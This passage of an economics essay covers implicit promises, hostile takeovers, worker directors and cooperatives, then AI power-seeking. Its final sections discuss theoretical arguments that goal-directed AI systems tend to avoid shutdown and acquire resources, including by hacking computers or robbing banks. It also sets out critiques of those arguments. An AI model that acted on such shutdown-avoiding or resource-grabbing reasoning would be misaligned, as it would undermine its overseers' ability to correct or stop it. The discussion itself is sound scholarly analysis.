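|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 76.0 | Yes |
| 5 per cent | 0.903 | 37.0 | Yes |
| 10 per cent | 0.855 | 23.6 | No |
| 20 per cent | 0.760 | 12.7 | No |

Gibbons and Henderson cite evidence that people respond to these incentives. In a laboratory experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, players cooperated more often when the game was more likely to continue. John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff found that suppliers in Vietnam in the 1990s gave buyers more time to pay if there were few similar suppliers within a kilometre. A buyer who failed to pay would have had trouble finding another supplier.

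### Firms close to failure

The owners are equally patient in every row of the table, but the firm stops keeping its promise once the yearly chance of closure passes about 7 per cent. Breaking the promise then costs it $4 million a year in lost cooperation, which makes closure more likely. Workers who understand this may withdraw their trust as soon as the firm looks weak, before it has broken any promise, so a firm in trouble only through bad luck can lose their cooperation when it most needs it.

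Airlines show part of this pattern. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* found that airlines' quality, measured by mishandled baggage and punctuality, fell when they were in financial distress. Customers seem to expect this. *Consumer Responses to Corporate Bankruptcy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes an experiment in which learning that a hypothetical firm was bankrupt reduced what people would pay by 22 per cent for airlines, 19 per cent for carmakers and 18 per cent for retailers. For airlines and retailers, a substantial part of the reduction came from fear that quality had already fallen.

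The need for trust also gives owners a reason to leave more capital in the firm. The payout-maximising firm described earlier, which earned $1 million a year on average, has almost no chance of running out of money within a year when its capital is $8.4 million. The chance is about 6 per cent at $3 million and 18 per cent at $2 million. If workers and suppliers withdraw when capital runs low, losses cost the owners more than the simple payout model assumes, so a value maximiser should keep a larger reserve.

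### When patience is not enough

A patient maximiser acts much like a firm that bargains with its stakeholders when those stakeholders notice broken promises, can withdraw their cooperation and see no end to the relationship. Otherwise, it may do much less for them than they could have obtained by bargaining for an enforceable agreement.

Suppose the firm could save $30 million by secretly using a material that wears out sooner, and its customers' trust is also worth $4 million a year. At a 5 per cent risk of closure, that trust is worth $37 million. The firm will use the better material only if it thinks customers have at least an 81 per cent chance of discovering the switch, so its patience gives it no reason to avoid harm that nobody will trace to it.

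Suppose the promise concerns retirement benefits again, but half the workers have no other job to go to and would work just as hard after a breach. Cancelling the benefits would then cost the firm $2 million a year instead of $4 million. The workers' trust would be worth only $18.5 million, so the firm would cancel. The workers with no other job to go to also have a poor disagreement point, which would weaken them in a negotiation, but a union that bargained for everyone could still win them a share of the gains by withholding all the workers' labour.

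If everyone knows when the firm will close, it has no reason to keep its word in the final year. Even if workers went on trusting it until then, the firm would do better to break its promise once fewer than ten years remained. Workers who foresee this will stop trusting it at that point. The firm then has less to lose by breaking its word earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each preceding year until no trust is left. People often cooperate anyway. Healy (2005) describes a result by Kreps and colleagues showing that when a few players might be people who always cooperate, selfish players imitate such people, which can produce full cooperation in the early rounds of a game with a known end.

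A promise can also fail because the reward for breaking it grows. If rising medical costs increased the possible saving from $30 million to $40 million, the firm with a 5 per cent risk of closure would cancel the benefits. Governments have behaved similarly towards foreign oil companies. Gibbons and Henderson cite a study by Sergei Guriev and colleagues that counted 98 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil assets between 1960 and 2006 and found that governments were more likely to seize the assets when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

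Patience can even help firms harm people outside the relationship. Companies that fix prices keep their promises to one another because a company that undercuts the rest would lose its share of future profits, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued that such agreements weaken in booms, when undercutting brings in the most extra sales, and found that profit margins did tend to be smaller then.

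### New owners and old promises

Stakeholders can still trust a firm whose owner plans to leave. Kreps showed how a reputation can belong to the firm's name instead of to any person. Suppose an owner plans to sell the firm next year, and a buyer would pay the $37 million that the workers' trust is worth. Cancelling the workers' benefits now would lower the sale price by that amount. A selfish owner with a short horizon therefore has the same reason to keep the promise as one who means to stay.

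*Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) examines promises that are no longer profitable to keep. Suppose the firm's yearly risk of closure has risen to 10 per cent. Cancelling the benefits would save $30 million and cost only $23.6 million in lost trust, but the manager feels bound by the promise and refuses. A buyer could pay shareholders a premium of less than $6.4 million, replace the manager, cancel the benefits and still make a profit. The workers would lose $30 million in benefits, plus whatever they would have gained from further cooperation. Shleifer and Summers conclude that a rise in share prices does not measure what a takeover adds to total surplus.

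They also explained why a buyer might try to profit by cutting wages. In their example, a firm has $100 of sales, a $70 wage bill and $10 of profit, and is worth $100 at a 10 per cent cost of capital. Wasting half its profits every year on projects worth half what they cost would reduce the firm's value by 25 per cent, while overpaying its workers by 5 per cent would reduce it by 35 per cent.

Shleifer and Summers's main case was the financier Carl Icahn's takeover of Trans World Airlines (TWA) in 1985. Icahn paid an average of about $20 for shares that had traded at $8, a total premium of $300 million to $400 million. Pilots accepted pay cuts of about 30 per cent and machinists 15 per cent, and TWA replaced many flight attendants with cheaper recruits. Shleifer and Summers estimated that this saved $200 million a year or more. They treated the saving as permanent and discounted it at 25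 per cent because TWA was risky, which gave a present value of $800 million. After subtracting $200 million for the shares and profit-sharing that workers received, they put the transfer from workers at $600 million, or one and a half times the premium.

That estimate depends on how long TWA could have kept paying the old wages. The government had recently deregulated American airlines, and new competitors paid less. If competition would have forced the same cuts within five years, the transfer was only about $340 million, which is no more than the premium. Shleifer and Summers also conceded that TWA did not quite fit their theory, since its managers had poor relations with the unions and resisted Icahn mainly to keep their own jobs.

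Two economists offered other explanations in comments published with the article. Oliver Williamson suggested that managers in protected industries overpay workers for a quiet life, until new competition makes this too expensive. In that case, the pay cuts need not break any promise, and customers eventually benefit through lower prices. Bengt Holmström asked why shareholders who could choose trustworthy managers could not also dismiss them and keep the whole gain instead of sharing it with a buyer. Shleifer and Summers answer that established managers largely control the board and the voting process. Holmström thought a buyer's advantage was instead a reputation for toughness, which managers who had given in to workers for years could not suddenly acquire.

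Later evidence gives the theory partial support. In *Do Hostile Takeovers Reduce Extramarginal Wage Payments?*, Gokhale, Groshen and Neumark (1995) found little evidence that buyers chose their targets to cut above-market pay. But they also found that such pay appeared to fall for longer-serving workers after hostile takeovers. Buyers may therefore break implicit promises even if they didn't buy the firm for that purpose.

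Job losses are harder to interpret. Lichtenberg and Siegel's *The Effect of Takeovers on the Employment and Wages* compares American workplaces that changed owners between 1977 and 1982 with others that did not. Employment growth was about 16 per cent lower in central offices that changed owners, but only 5 per cent lower in production plants. New owners may have removed unnecessary staff, but Shleifer and Summers point out that a central-office employee who now produces little may be receiving a promised reward for earlier work. The comparison also includes friendly takeovers, to which Shleifer and Summers's theory does not apply.

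A takeover can also harm people to whom the firm promised nothing. The steelmaker Youngstown Sheet and Tube was taken over in 1970 and 1979, and it laid off more than 6,000 workers between 1977 and 1979. Local bankruptcies rose from 769 in 1977 to 1,948 in 1981, and the median price of a used home fell by 23 per cent in 1981. Shareholders received none of what shopkeepers and homeowners lost. The takeovers' role is uncertain, because the layoffs began seven years after the first takeover and other local mills were also cutting jobs.

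### What an agent gains by binding itself

Workers at the firm with a 10 per cent yearly risk of closure may know from the start that it would gain by cancelling their benefits. In that case, if the manager is free to choose the most profitable action each year, they will never trust the firm, and it will never earn the extra $4 million a year. If the firm can bind itself to pay the benefits, they will trust it, and the extra earnings will be worth $27.6 million, counting the current year. By binding itself, the firm gives up the chance to save $30 million later, but it would never have had that chance without the workers' trust.

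Jensen's rule, "maximise long-run value", can therefore lead to different conduct depending on when the manager applies it. A manager who chooses a policy once, at the beginning, will want to make the promise binding, while one who reconsiders every year will want to break it. Applying the rule at the beginning can justify a commitment that prevents the manager from following it later.

Shleifer and Summers argued that when a promise is too vague for a written contract, shareholders can appoint managers who will keep their word even when doing so is unprofitable, and make those managers hard to remove. Families that own firms may raise their heirs to feel responsible for employees. A manager who spent 20 or 30 years rising through a company with colleagues' help may feel a similar obligation. Shareholders benefit from this loyalty when they recruit workers, but later they have a reason to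 welcome a buyer who does not share it.

This argument holds only if managers care about more than their reputations. Shleifer and Summers noted that travellers tip as much as regular customers do, even though they may never return to the restaurant. Most American firms with traditional pension plans also raised payments after the inflation of the late 1970s, although their contracts did not require it. Dupont and Karpoff (2025) model this motive by assuming that people who break a promise face others' disapproval and the discomfort of acting against their own values. In their model, this motive can either replace or reinforce legal and market penalties.

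Making managers hard to remove also protects those who are lazy or incompetent. And if workers already expect takeovers, they will put less value on a promise that depends on one manager's character. Holmström pointed out that the price a buyer will pay already reflects any loss of trust within the target firm. It does not reflect the loss at other firms, whose workers may trust their own employers less after seeing the takeover. He thought there was little evidence of that wider damage, and Shleifer and Summers admitted that they had much less support for it than for the transfers.

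### Many divisions can last

Suppose the workers' cooperation adds $10 million a year, of which the firm receives $4 million and the workers receive $6 million. At a 5 per cent risk of closure, keeping its promise is worthwhile for the firm only if it receives at least $3.24 million a year. The workers will cooperate for anything better than what they could get without the firm's trust. Any division that gives the firm between $3.24 million and just under $10 million can therefore last, provided each side expects the other to withdraw if it takes more than its share itself. With no risk of closure, the firm's minimum falls to $1.58 million, so greater patience makes more divisions possible. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem.

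Patience has the opposite effect in Rubinstein's bargaining model, where two equally patient sides approach an equal split as offers become more frequent. His negotiators divide the gains once, and their agreement is binding. In the repeated game, nobody enforces the division, so it depends on what each side expects and is willing to punish. An equal split can last, but so can one that leaves the workers with almost nothing. To choose between them, the parties need something else, such as bargaining power, custom or a shared idea of fairness.

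Custom works only if both sides understand it the same way. After the Swiss bank Credit Suisse took control of the American investment bank First Boston, the whole industry had two poor years, and First Boston paid bonuses similar to its rivals'. In the third year, First Boston did better than before but worse than its rivals, and its bonuses rose but stayed below theirs. Gibbons and Henderson report that First Boston's bankers thought the rule was to match the market, while the Swiss thought it was to pay for performance. Both rules had given the same result while all the banks were doing equally badly. Credit Suisse kept to its own rule, and many prominent bankers left.

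Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, faced a similar question when losses abroad outweighed record earnings at its Cleveland plant. It had always paid large bonuses at its own discretion and had never needed to decide whether they depended on the plant's profits or the whole company's. Lincoln based the bonuses on the plant's profits and borrowed money to pay them.

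## What happened when companies gave stakeholders a voice or a claim

Stakeholders sometimes have more than a firm's reputation to rely on. A law can widen directors' duties or give workers seats on the board, and some firms belong to their workers or to a foundation. Economists and lawyers have studied these firms to see whether wages, investment and survival change as the two models predict.

### What the law requires of directors

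The many people who believe that the law obliges every company to maximise profit usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1919 decision of the Michigan Supreme Court. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although his company had plenty of cash. He wanted to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, build a huge new plant and employ more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and it ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the new plant, because judges are not business experts.

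That refusal is more typical of American courts than the dividend order. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake in a decision. Directors can raise wages or cut prices if they believe this will help the company in the long run, and they rarely have to prove it. Ford hurt his case by giving the court the impression that he thought the company had made too much money.

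Directors who openly reject shareholders' interests are in a weaker legal position. The website craigslist carries most of its advertisements free. Its founder and its chief executive adopted a poison pill to protect its public-service culture from eBay, which owned 28 per cent of the shares. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down the defence because its stated purpose was to stop the company from seeking more value for its shareholders. The court did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements. Delaware law is stricter when directors sell control of a company for cash, and requires them to seek the best price available because the shareholders will have no stake in the company's future.

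Delaware law also requires directors to pursue the value of their own company, even if this harms other companies in their shareholders' portfolios. In a 2024 case against Meta's directors, an investor argued that they should consider such harm, but the court disagreed.

Other laws give stakeholders more recognition. More than thirty American states, though not Delaware, have constituency statutes, which allow but do not require directors to consider employees, suppliers, customers and communities when deciding whether to sell a company. These statutes do not specify how to settle conflicts between the groups. In Britain, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders and, in doing so, to "have regard to" employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. The section also allows a company to adopt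 other purposes.

Owners who want a firmer commitment can form a benefit corporation, which most American states now allow. In Delaware's version, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and normally only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares.

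Recent American reforms have mostly protected directors from lawsuits. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner, and in May Texas wrote the business judgment rule into its statutes for listed companies. Neither change gave workers or customers new rights. The law in these places usually makes shareholders the intended beneficiaries, but it gives directors wide discretion over how to serve them and lets owners choose another purpose from the start.

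### Three reforms that put workers on boards

Many European countries go further and let workers elect some of a company's directors. Simply comparing firms with and without worker directors would be misleading. In Norway, for example, firms with worker directors pay higher wages, but mainly because they are larger and more unionised. The best evidence comes from laws that applied to some firms but not to very similar ones.

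Until 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give workers at least a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the executives, sets their pay and approves large investments. A last-minute political compromise abolished the rule for smaller corporations that registered on or after 10 August 1994 and kept it for older ones. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared corporations registered in the two years before that date with those registered in the two years after. As a check, they also looked at limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules did not change. Among small listed corporations, workers held 29 per cent of the seats in the older group and about 3 per cent in the younger.

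Finland introduced a gentler system of worker representation in 1991 for firms with at least 150 employees. Workers and managers could agree on any form of representation, and most chose an advisory council. If they could not agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on a board or management group. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024) followed firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 and compared them with firms that had 50 to 149.

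In 2015, France extended its requirement for worker directors to private firms with at least 1,000 employees, which had to appoint one or two. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025), in *A Seat at the Table*, compared firms just above and just below that size. Because stricter rules on mass dismissals had applied at the same threshold since 2002, the researchers looked at how the gap between the two groups changed after the reform.

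| Effect of representation | Germany | Finland | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.4 to 2.3 per cent higher, allowing for differences between workers; could be zero | 1.6 per cent higher on the same basis; borderline | Between no change and 2.4 per cent higher; mostly could be zero |
| Capital | 56 to 80 per cent more per worker; very imprecise | 4 per cent more per worker; could be zero | No clear change |
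| Survival | No difference | 3.7 percentage points higher; borderline | Not measured |

Bargaining theory predicts larger changes in pay than German studies have found, if a board seat gives workers more power. Jäger and colleagues used Nash's model, in which workers get what they could earn elsewhere plus a share of the firm's surplus, φ, that depends on their bargaining power. Suppose a worker could earn €30,000 elsewhere and the surplus per worker is €20,000. If board seats raised φ from 0.1 to 0.2, the wage would rise from €32,000 to €34,000, or about 6 per cent. The most precise German estimates rule out a rise of more than 4 per cent. American union members, by comparison, typically earn 10 to 20 per cent more than other workers.

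Jäger and colleagues also tested φ more directly. If board seats gave workers more power over pay, wages should rise more steeply with a firm's productivity. In the younger corporations, 10 per cent more output per worker went with wages about 0.7 per cent higher. The figure was almost the same in the older corporations, which had worker directors.

The prediction about investment was less accurate. In 1979, Michael Jensen and William Meckling warned that workers with board seats would consume the firm's assets and deter investors, a form of hold-up. The German corporations with worker directors had more capital per worker than those without. The size of that difference is too uncertain to rely on, but the result is hard to reconcile with a collapse in investment. The number of new corporations did not jump after the cut-off date, so founders were not rushing to avoid the rule either.

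### Why a board seat changed so little

Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, offer three explanations for the small effects. Worker directors are almost always a minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European firms already consulted their workers informally. Unions and labour laws may already have dealt with the problems that worker directors would address.

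The first explanation fits the bargaining model well. Workers with a third of the votes can argue for a plan, but they cannot block a decision or withhold anything they could not withhold before, so their seats do not change what either side gets if they fail to agree. The German result is therefore weak evidence against bargaining as a description of firms, but much stronger evidence against the belief that minority representation transfers a great deal of money to workers or ruins investment.

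Finland's results suggest that worker representation can help by spreading information. Output per worker rose by about 7 per cent, and the share of workers leaving each year for unemployment or other non-work fell by about 2 percentage points, from roughly 16 per cent. A severe recession began at about the same time. Managers who share the accounts with workers' representatives can more easily convince them that orders have fallen, and workers may then accept changes that save jobs.

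These Finnish estimates depend on how Harju and colleagues adjust for differences between firms. When they do not compare each firm with its own past, the fall in job losses shrinks to less than 1 point and could be zero, and the productivity gain becomes uncertain too. If the gains are real, profit-maximising firms should have introduced such councils without a law, but about half the firms just above the threshold adopted representation only because of the reform. Their managers may have overlooked a profitable practice, or feared that workers would later use the information to demand more pay. Harju and colleagues found no change in profit margins.

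French employers and unions have a much more hostile relationship, so France is a useful test of whether the other results depend on a cooperative culture. Mina and colleagues found no harm to productivity or profits from worker directors. In most of their estimates, the share of workers on fixed-term contracts fell by 1 to 2 percentage points, from about 5 per cent. They found weaker evidence that fewer workers left their firms. Worker directors seem to have won workers some job security but little extra pay.

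Stronger representation may have stronger effects. German firms with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the board seats, although the chair, usually chosen by shareholders, can break a tie. *Employee Board Representation and Capital Investment* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares firms on either side of that threshold. Growing firms with equally split boards responded more strongly to investment opportunities, while shrinking ones were slower to cut back, especially where labour was a large part of the business. *Board-Level Employee Representation and Risk Sharing Between Shareholders and Employees* (Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp, 2025) shows that after the 1976 law that created these boards, firms' spending on labour followed their revenue less closely, which made employees' incomes safer and shareholders' profits riskier.

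Workers who depend on one firm and shareholders who can spread their risks might strike this kind of bargain. But a reluctance to close failing plants could also lower total surplus, and neither study establishes whether the workers gained more than the shareholders lost. Evidence on pay at firms with worker directors is mixed. An early study by Jan Svejnar attributed a 6 per cent rise in wages to equal boards in the German coal and steel industries after 1951, but it compared whole industries. Scarpino, in *Economic Democracy at Work*, finds that German firms with worker directors paid out a larger share of their value added to labour in 2023 and 2024, but this is a correlation, and such firms may differ in other ways.

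Effects on a whole economy are harder to measure. Jäger and Schoefer report a study of ten major reforms in European democracies between 1960 and 2019. It found no significant change in wage growth, labour's share of income or growth in output per person, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects in either direction.

### What directors negotiated for other people

Constituency statutes test a different idea, that directors will look after stakeholders if the law allows them to. Unions supported these statutes in the era of hostile takeovers because they hoped directors would use them to prevent layoffs. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined the terms of 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. The companies came from 17 states with constituency statutes. Private equity buyers have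 strong incentives to cut costs and often reduce employment, so directors who cared about workers had good reason to ask for terms that protected them.

The directors negotiated substantial premiums over the previous share price for shareholders, and often extra payments and a promise of continued employment for executives. In the vast majority of deals, however, they negotiated no limit on layoffs, and employees had no right to enforce the few limits that existed. Some buyers pledged to keep a headquarters in place or to continue local philanthropy, but these pledges were vague, and the communities could not enforce them either.

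Bebchuk and colleagues did not compare these deals with sales in states without such statutes. They argue that no comparison was needed, because a law cannot have produced protections that do not exist. This is correct for the deals' written terms. Some employees and suppliers already had contracts that protected them in a sale, but the statutes were meant to fill the gaps in those contracts.

The sample contains only completed sales, which is a harder problem because directors who worried about workers may have turned buyers away. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that such directors would usually do better to accept an offer and negotiate protections, so some of the 110 agreements should contain them. That reply works for buyers who could make the company more productive, but a buyer whose whole profit would come from cutting pay and jobs would withdraw if the directors insisted on protections.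 The sample could therefore be missing some cases in which directors refused such buyers to protect workers.

Bebchuk and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the result is the one Bebchuk and Tallarita gave in 2020, that directors lack an incentive to protect stakeholders. They also considered whether directors misunderstood the statutes, feared that courts would follow Delaware's rule on seeking the best price, or needed shareholders' approval, and concluded that none of these could explain the pattern. The finding strongly supports the objection that managerial discretion does not protect stakeholders. It also fits the bargaining model, since workers took no part in the negotiation and could not block the deal.

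However, directors of a continuing company may treat stakeholders better than these deals suggest. In a sale, the selling shareholders will not need the workers' cooperation again, and many directors are about to leave.

### Firms that workers or foundations control

Some firms avoid the conflict between workers and outside shareholders by giving workers full control. Economists have long expected such firms to fail more often. One reason is that workers who leave a cooperative usually lose any claim on its future income. A machine that costs $100,000 might earn $20,000 a year for ten years, repaying its cost twice over. Workers who expect to stay only four years would recover $80,000, so they might vote against buying it. Cooperatives may also struggle to borrow, because lenders fear that members will pay themselves too much.

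In *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, Burdín (2013) used social security records from Uruguay to compare how often worker-managed and conventional firms closed. The records covered 29,125 firms that opened between 1997 and 2009, including 223 managed by their workers. About 40 per cent of the worker-managed firms closed during the period, compared with 53 per cent of the conventional ones.

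That comparison favours cooperatives, because a cooperative needs at least six members, whereas most conventional firms started with fewer than six workers. Cooperatives also pay less payroll tax. Burdín therefore left out the smallest firms and adjusted for taxes, initial size, average wage, industry and year of opening. At any given age, a worker-managed firm was still 29 per cent less likely to close.

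The overall result comes from services, where worker-managed firms had a 46 per cent lower risk of closure. There was no clear difference in manufacturing or transport. This fits the theory about investment, since service firms usually need less equipment. Worker-managed firms also had steadier employment and more variable wages, which suggests that members preferred cutting their own pay in bad years to losing colleagues.

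People who choose to found cooperatives may be unusually committed or may already trust one another. Burdín's statistical models allow for unmeasured differences between firms, but they cannot remove this kind of selection if the people who start cooperatives are also those who succeed at running them. The records also count a firm as closed if another company buys it, although Burdín thinks this was rare in Uruguay.

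Burdín's study undermines the claim that competition eliminates firms that serve someone other than investors, but it does not show that worker control would help an average firm. Worker-managed firms made up less than 1 per cent of the sample, and Burdín concludes that they are probably rare more because they are hard to start than because they tend to fail.

The founders of some large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, gave control to foundations, which have no owners of their own and often have a duty to preserve the business. In 2018, Steen Thomsen and three colleagues reported that foundation-owned Danish companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others. The theorem about payout-maximising firms and ruin predicts this for an owner content to leave money in the business.

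But founders are more likely to give a foundation a thriving company than a failing one, so a company's early success could explain both its foundation ownership and its long life. No government has imposed foundation ownership on some firms but not others, so researchers have no comparison like the one Germany's 1994 reform provided. Foundation-owned companies show that a firm can last and prosper without owners who want the largest payout, but it is unknown how much of their longevity comes from foundation ownership.

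### Do investors underprice satisfied workers?

Even if treating employees well raises a company's long-run value, managers might neglect it because investors overlook the benefit. In 2011 Alex Edmans, a finance professor, tested whether investors do overlook it, using an annual list of the 100 best companies to work for in America. If the market had priced these companies correctly, their shares should have earned ordinary returns after each list appeared. From 1984 to 2009 they earned 3.5 percentage points a year more than standard measures of risk predicted, and 2.1 points more than companies in the same industries. Their profits also tended to exceed analysts' forecasts.

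Hamid Boustanifar and Young Dae Kang extended the test to 2020 and found an advantage of 2 to 2.7 percentage points a year. Because Edmans measured returns after the list came out, a company's past success cannot easily explain them. Satisfied employees might still be a sign of something else that investors missed, such as good management. Companies also have to apply for a place on the list, so the sample is partly self-selected.

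High returns also do not prove that treating employees well pays for itself. Suppose a company spends $20 a share on its employees and eventually gains $15 from their extra effort, but investors at first expect only $5. The shares will rise by $10 as investors discover their mistake, even though the policy has cost the owners a net $5. Edmans's result is therefore better evidence that investors undervalue employee satisfaction than that companies should spend more on it.

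It is still a problem for the argument that owners can use the share price to check their managers every day. A manager paid according to this year's price has too little reason to build goodwill that investors will recognise only later. This criticism does not refute the advice to maximise long-run value, but it does make the current share price a less reliable guide to whether a manager is following that advice.

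The benefit also seems to depend on where a company operates. Edmans and three co-authors later studied lists from 30 countries and found higher returns where firms can hire and fire easily, as in the United States and Britain, but not in heavily regulated labour markets such as Germany's. They suggest that treating workers well helps a company most when workers can easily move to a better employer. Where the law already guarantees decent conditions, spending more on employees may add little to the owners' returns.

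## Agents that need resources and agents that serve several people

The resource-maximising and bargaining models also apply to agents other than firms, such as charities, governments and computer programs. A profit-maximising firm treats money as an end, but its owners want money to buy other things, and most agents are more like the owners. An agent that wants money as an end always prefers more, although it must still choose between the highest average fortune and the highest typical one. If an agent wants money only as a means, it stops seeking more when more would no longer help, or when getting it would require giving up something the agent values more.

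### Why many goals call for the same resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *Paper on the basic AI drives* (2007) that artificial systems with goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a motive to break into computers and rob banks, even though its goal is harmless.

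In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to seek survival, resources, better technology and greater intelligence, and to try to keep their present goals, because these things all help with a wide range of goals. He called this general claim instrumental convergence.

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that this inference combines two claims, that something is useful to have and that it is worth pursuing, and that the first can be true without the second. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because most would rather spend the time on something else. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most people would not rob a bank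 even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, has a motive to rob banks because it cares only about chess.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about part of this argument. The model has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent receives a reward in each state, and its actions determine the next state.

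Suppose a robot can shut down for good or go to either of two rooms and stay there. The three options give rewards of 3, 1 and 0 an hour, in some order, and the robot wants the highest average reward in the long run. In two of the six possible assignments of rewards, shutdown gives 3, so the robot shuts down. In the other four, it goes to a room. With nine rooms instead of two, the robot would avoid shutdown in 90 per cent of the possible assignments.

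The theorem generalises this count to every way of assigning any list of rewards to the states. If the places where the agent can settle after one choice include a matching copy of those it can reach after another, at least as many assignments favour the first choice as favour the second. Shutdown is a single place that the agent can never leave, so this comparison usually favours the other choice.

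Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one place has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two places has a power of 2/3. But the choice that gives more power is not always the best one. Suppose a northern road leads to three towns, while a north-eastern road leads to two of them but gets there sooner. The northern road gives more power (3/4 against 2/3). If each town is equally likely to be the best one, though, the north-eastern road is the right choice two times out of three.

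This theorem is about keeping options open and does not mention money or raw materials. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They also caution that real agents rarely find the best policy or observe everything around them, and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of random ones.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped some of these assumptions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found that the agent need not be optimal as long as changing its settings can redirect it. For example, a device with a dial numbered 1 to 6 might choose A at 1 and B at every other setting. It maximises nothing, but five of its six settings produce B, so if B leaves more options open than A, most settings keep more options open. A device that chooses A at every setting can't be redirected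 and has no such tendency.

Training does not necessarily remove the problem. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives the example of a video game in which the coin is always at the end of the level. An agent could learn to seek either the coin or the end of the level, since both goals earn full reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

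Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent that can shut down in a situation unlike any it met in training. Its past rewards do not determine how much it values the new states. If the agent is patient enough and could keep returning to any of *n* new states indefinitely, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown. To treat this fraction as a probability, they assume that training picks one of those goals at random. They also assume that no reward is negative and that the agent cannot get back to any state it saw in training.

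Thorstad's best objection is that such counts depend on how the modeller describes shutdown. Suppose the designers of the robot with two rooms replace shutdown with a standby mode that has eight states, in which the robot harmlessly counts sheep. Eight of the ten states where it can settle are now standby states, so 80 per cent of reward assignments send it to standby. If this would work on a real robot, the danger is easy to remove, but if it would fail because the robot treats all eight states as much the same, then counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour. The choice of numéraire caused a similar problem for profit, since it changed the answer despite having no practical meaning.

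Thorstad also doubts that advanced agents' goals will resemble a random draw. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a bad way to pursue a goal, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do when acting on its own.

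### When more resources help with any goal

Gallow used decision theory to ask which choices an agent would favour if its desires were drawn at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and allow more choices later, but none towards survival or acquiring resources as such.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the original claim by comparing everything an agent could bring about from each position. Suppose an agent can back one of three projects, only one of which will go ahead. With a small budget, the project it backs has a 50 per cent chance, and the other two have 25 per cent each. With a large budget, the chances are 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Unless the agent is indifferent between all three projects, it will want the large budget, whichever project it prefers.

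Such an agent would also take risks to get the large budget. If it cares about only one project, it would accept up to a 37.5 per cent chance of losing that project in return for the budget, because a 62.5 per cent chance of getting an 80 per cent chance of success equals the 50 per cent chance it would otherwise have. Tarsney similarly argues that survival never narrows what an agent can achieve if a living agent could do nothing and so produce the same results as a dead one.

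Tarsney concedes that real choices seldom have this structure. If one budget is better for the first project and another is better for the second, we can't predict which the agent will choose without knowing its goals. He therefore thinks the argument is little help in predicting what agents will do in most situations. He thinks it helps more when an agent has a chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that power would let it achieve almost anything. A general resource such as money is useful for most goals, but how much of it an agent will seek, and what it will do to get it, depend on its other goals.

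### One agent with several principals

An agent may also act for people who want different things. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider an agent, such as a robot, a company or a web service, that two or more principals build or hire together. The principals want its policy to be Pareto efficient, meaning that none of them could gain without another losing.

If they agree about how likely each outcome is, a theorem of John Harsanyi's describes every efficient policy. For two principals with utilities *U*₁ and *U*₂, each such policy maximises the expected value of

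*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

for some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, neither of them negative. The weights stay the same whatever the agent later observes.

In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are the two principals' expected utilities. The agent can choose between policies by lottery, so the points fill a shape with no dents or holes. A straight line can touch such a shape at any efficient point without cutting through it, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

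In the earlier factory example, shareholders get 60 and workers get 40 under plan A, while shareholders get 50 and workers get 70 under plan B. If the weights add up to one, plan A has the higher weighted total when the shareholders' weight is above 3/4, and plan B does when it is below.

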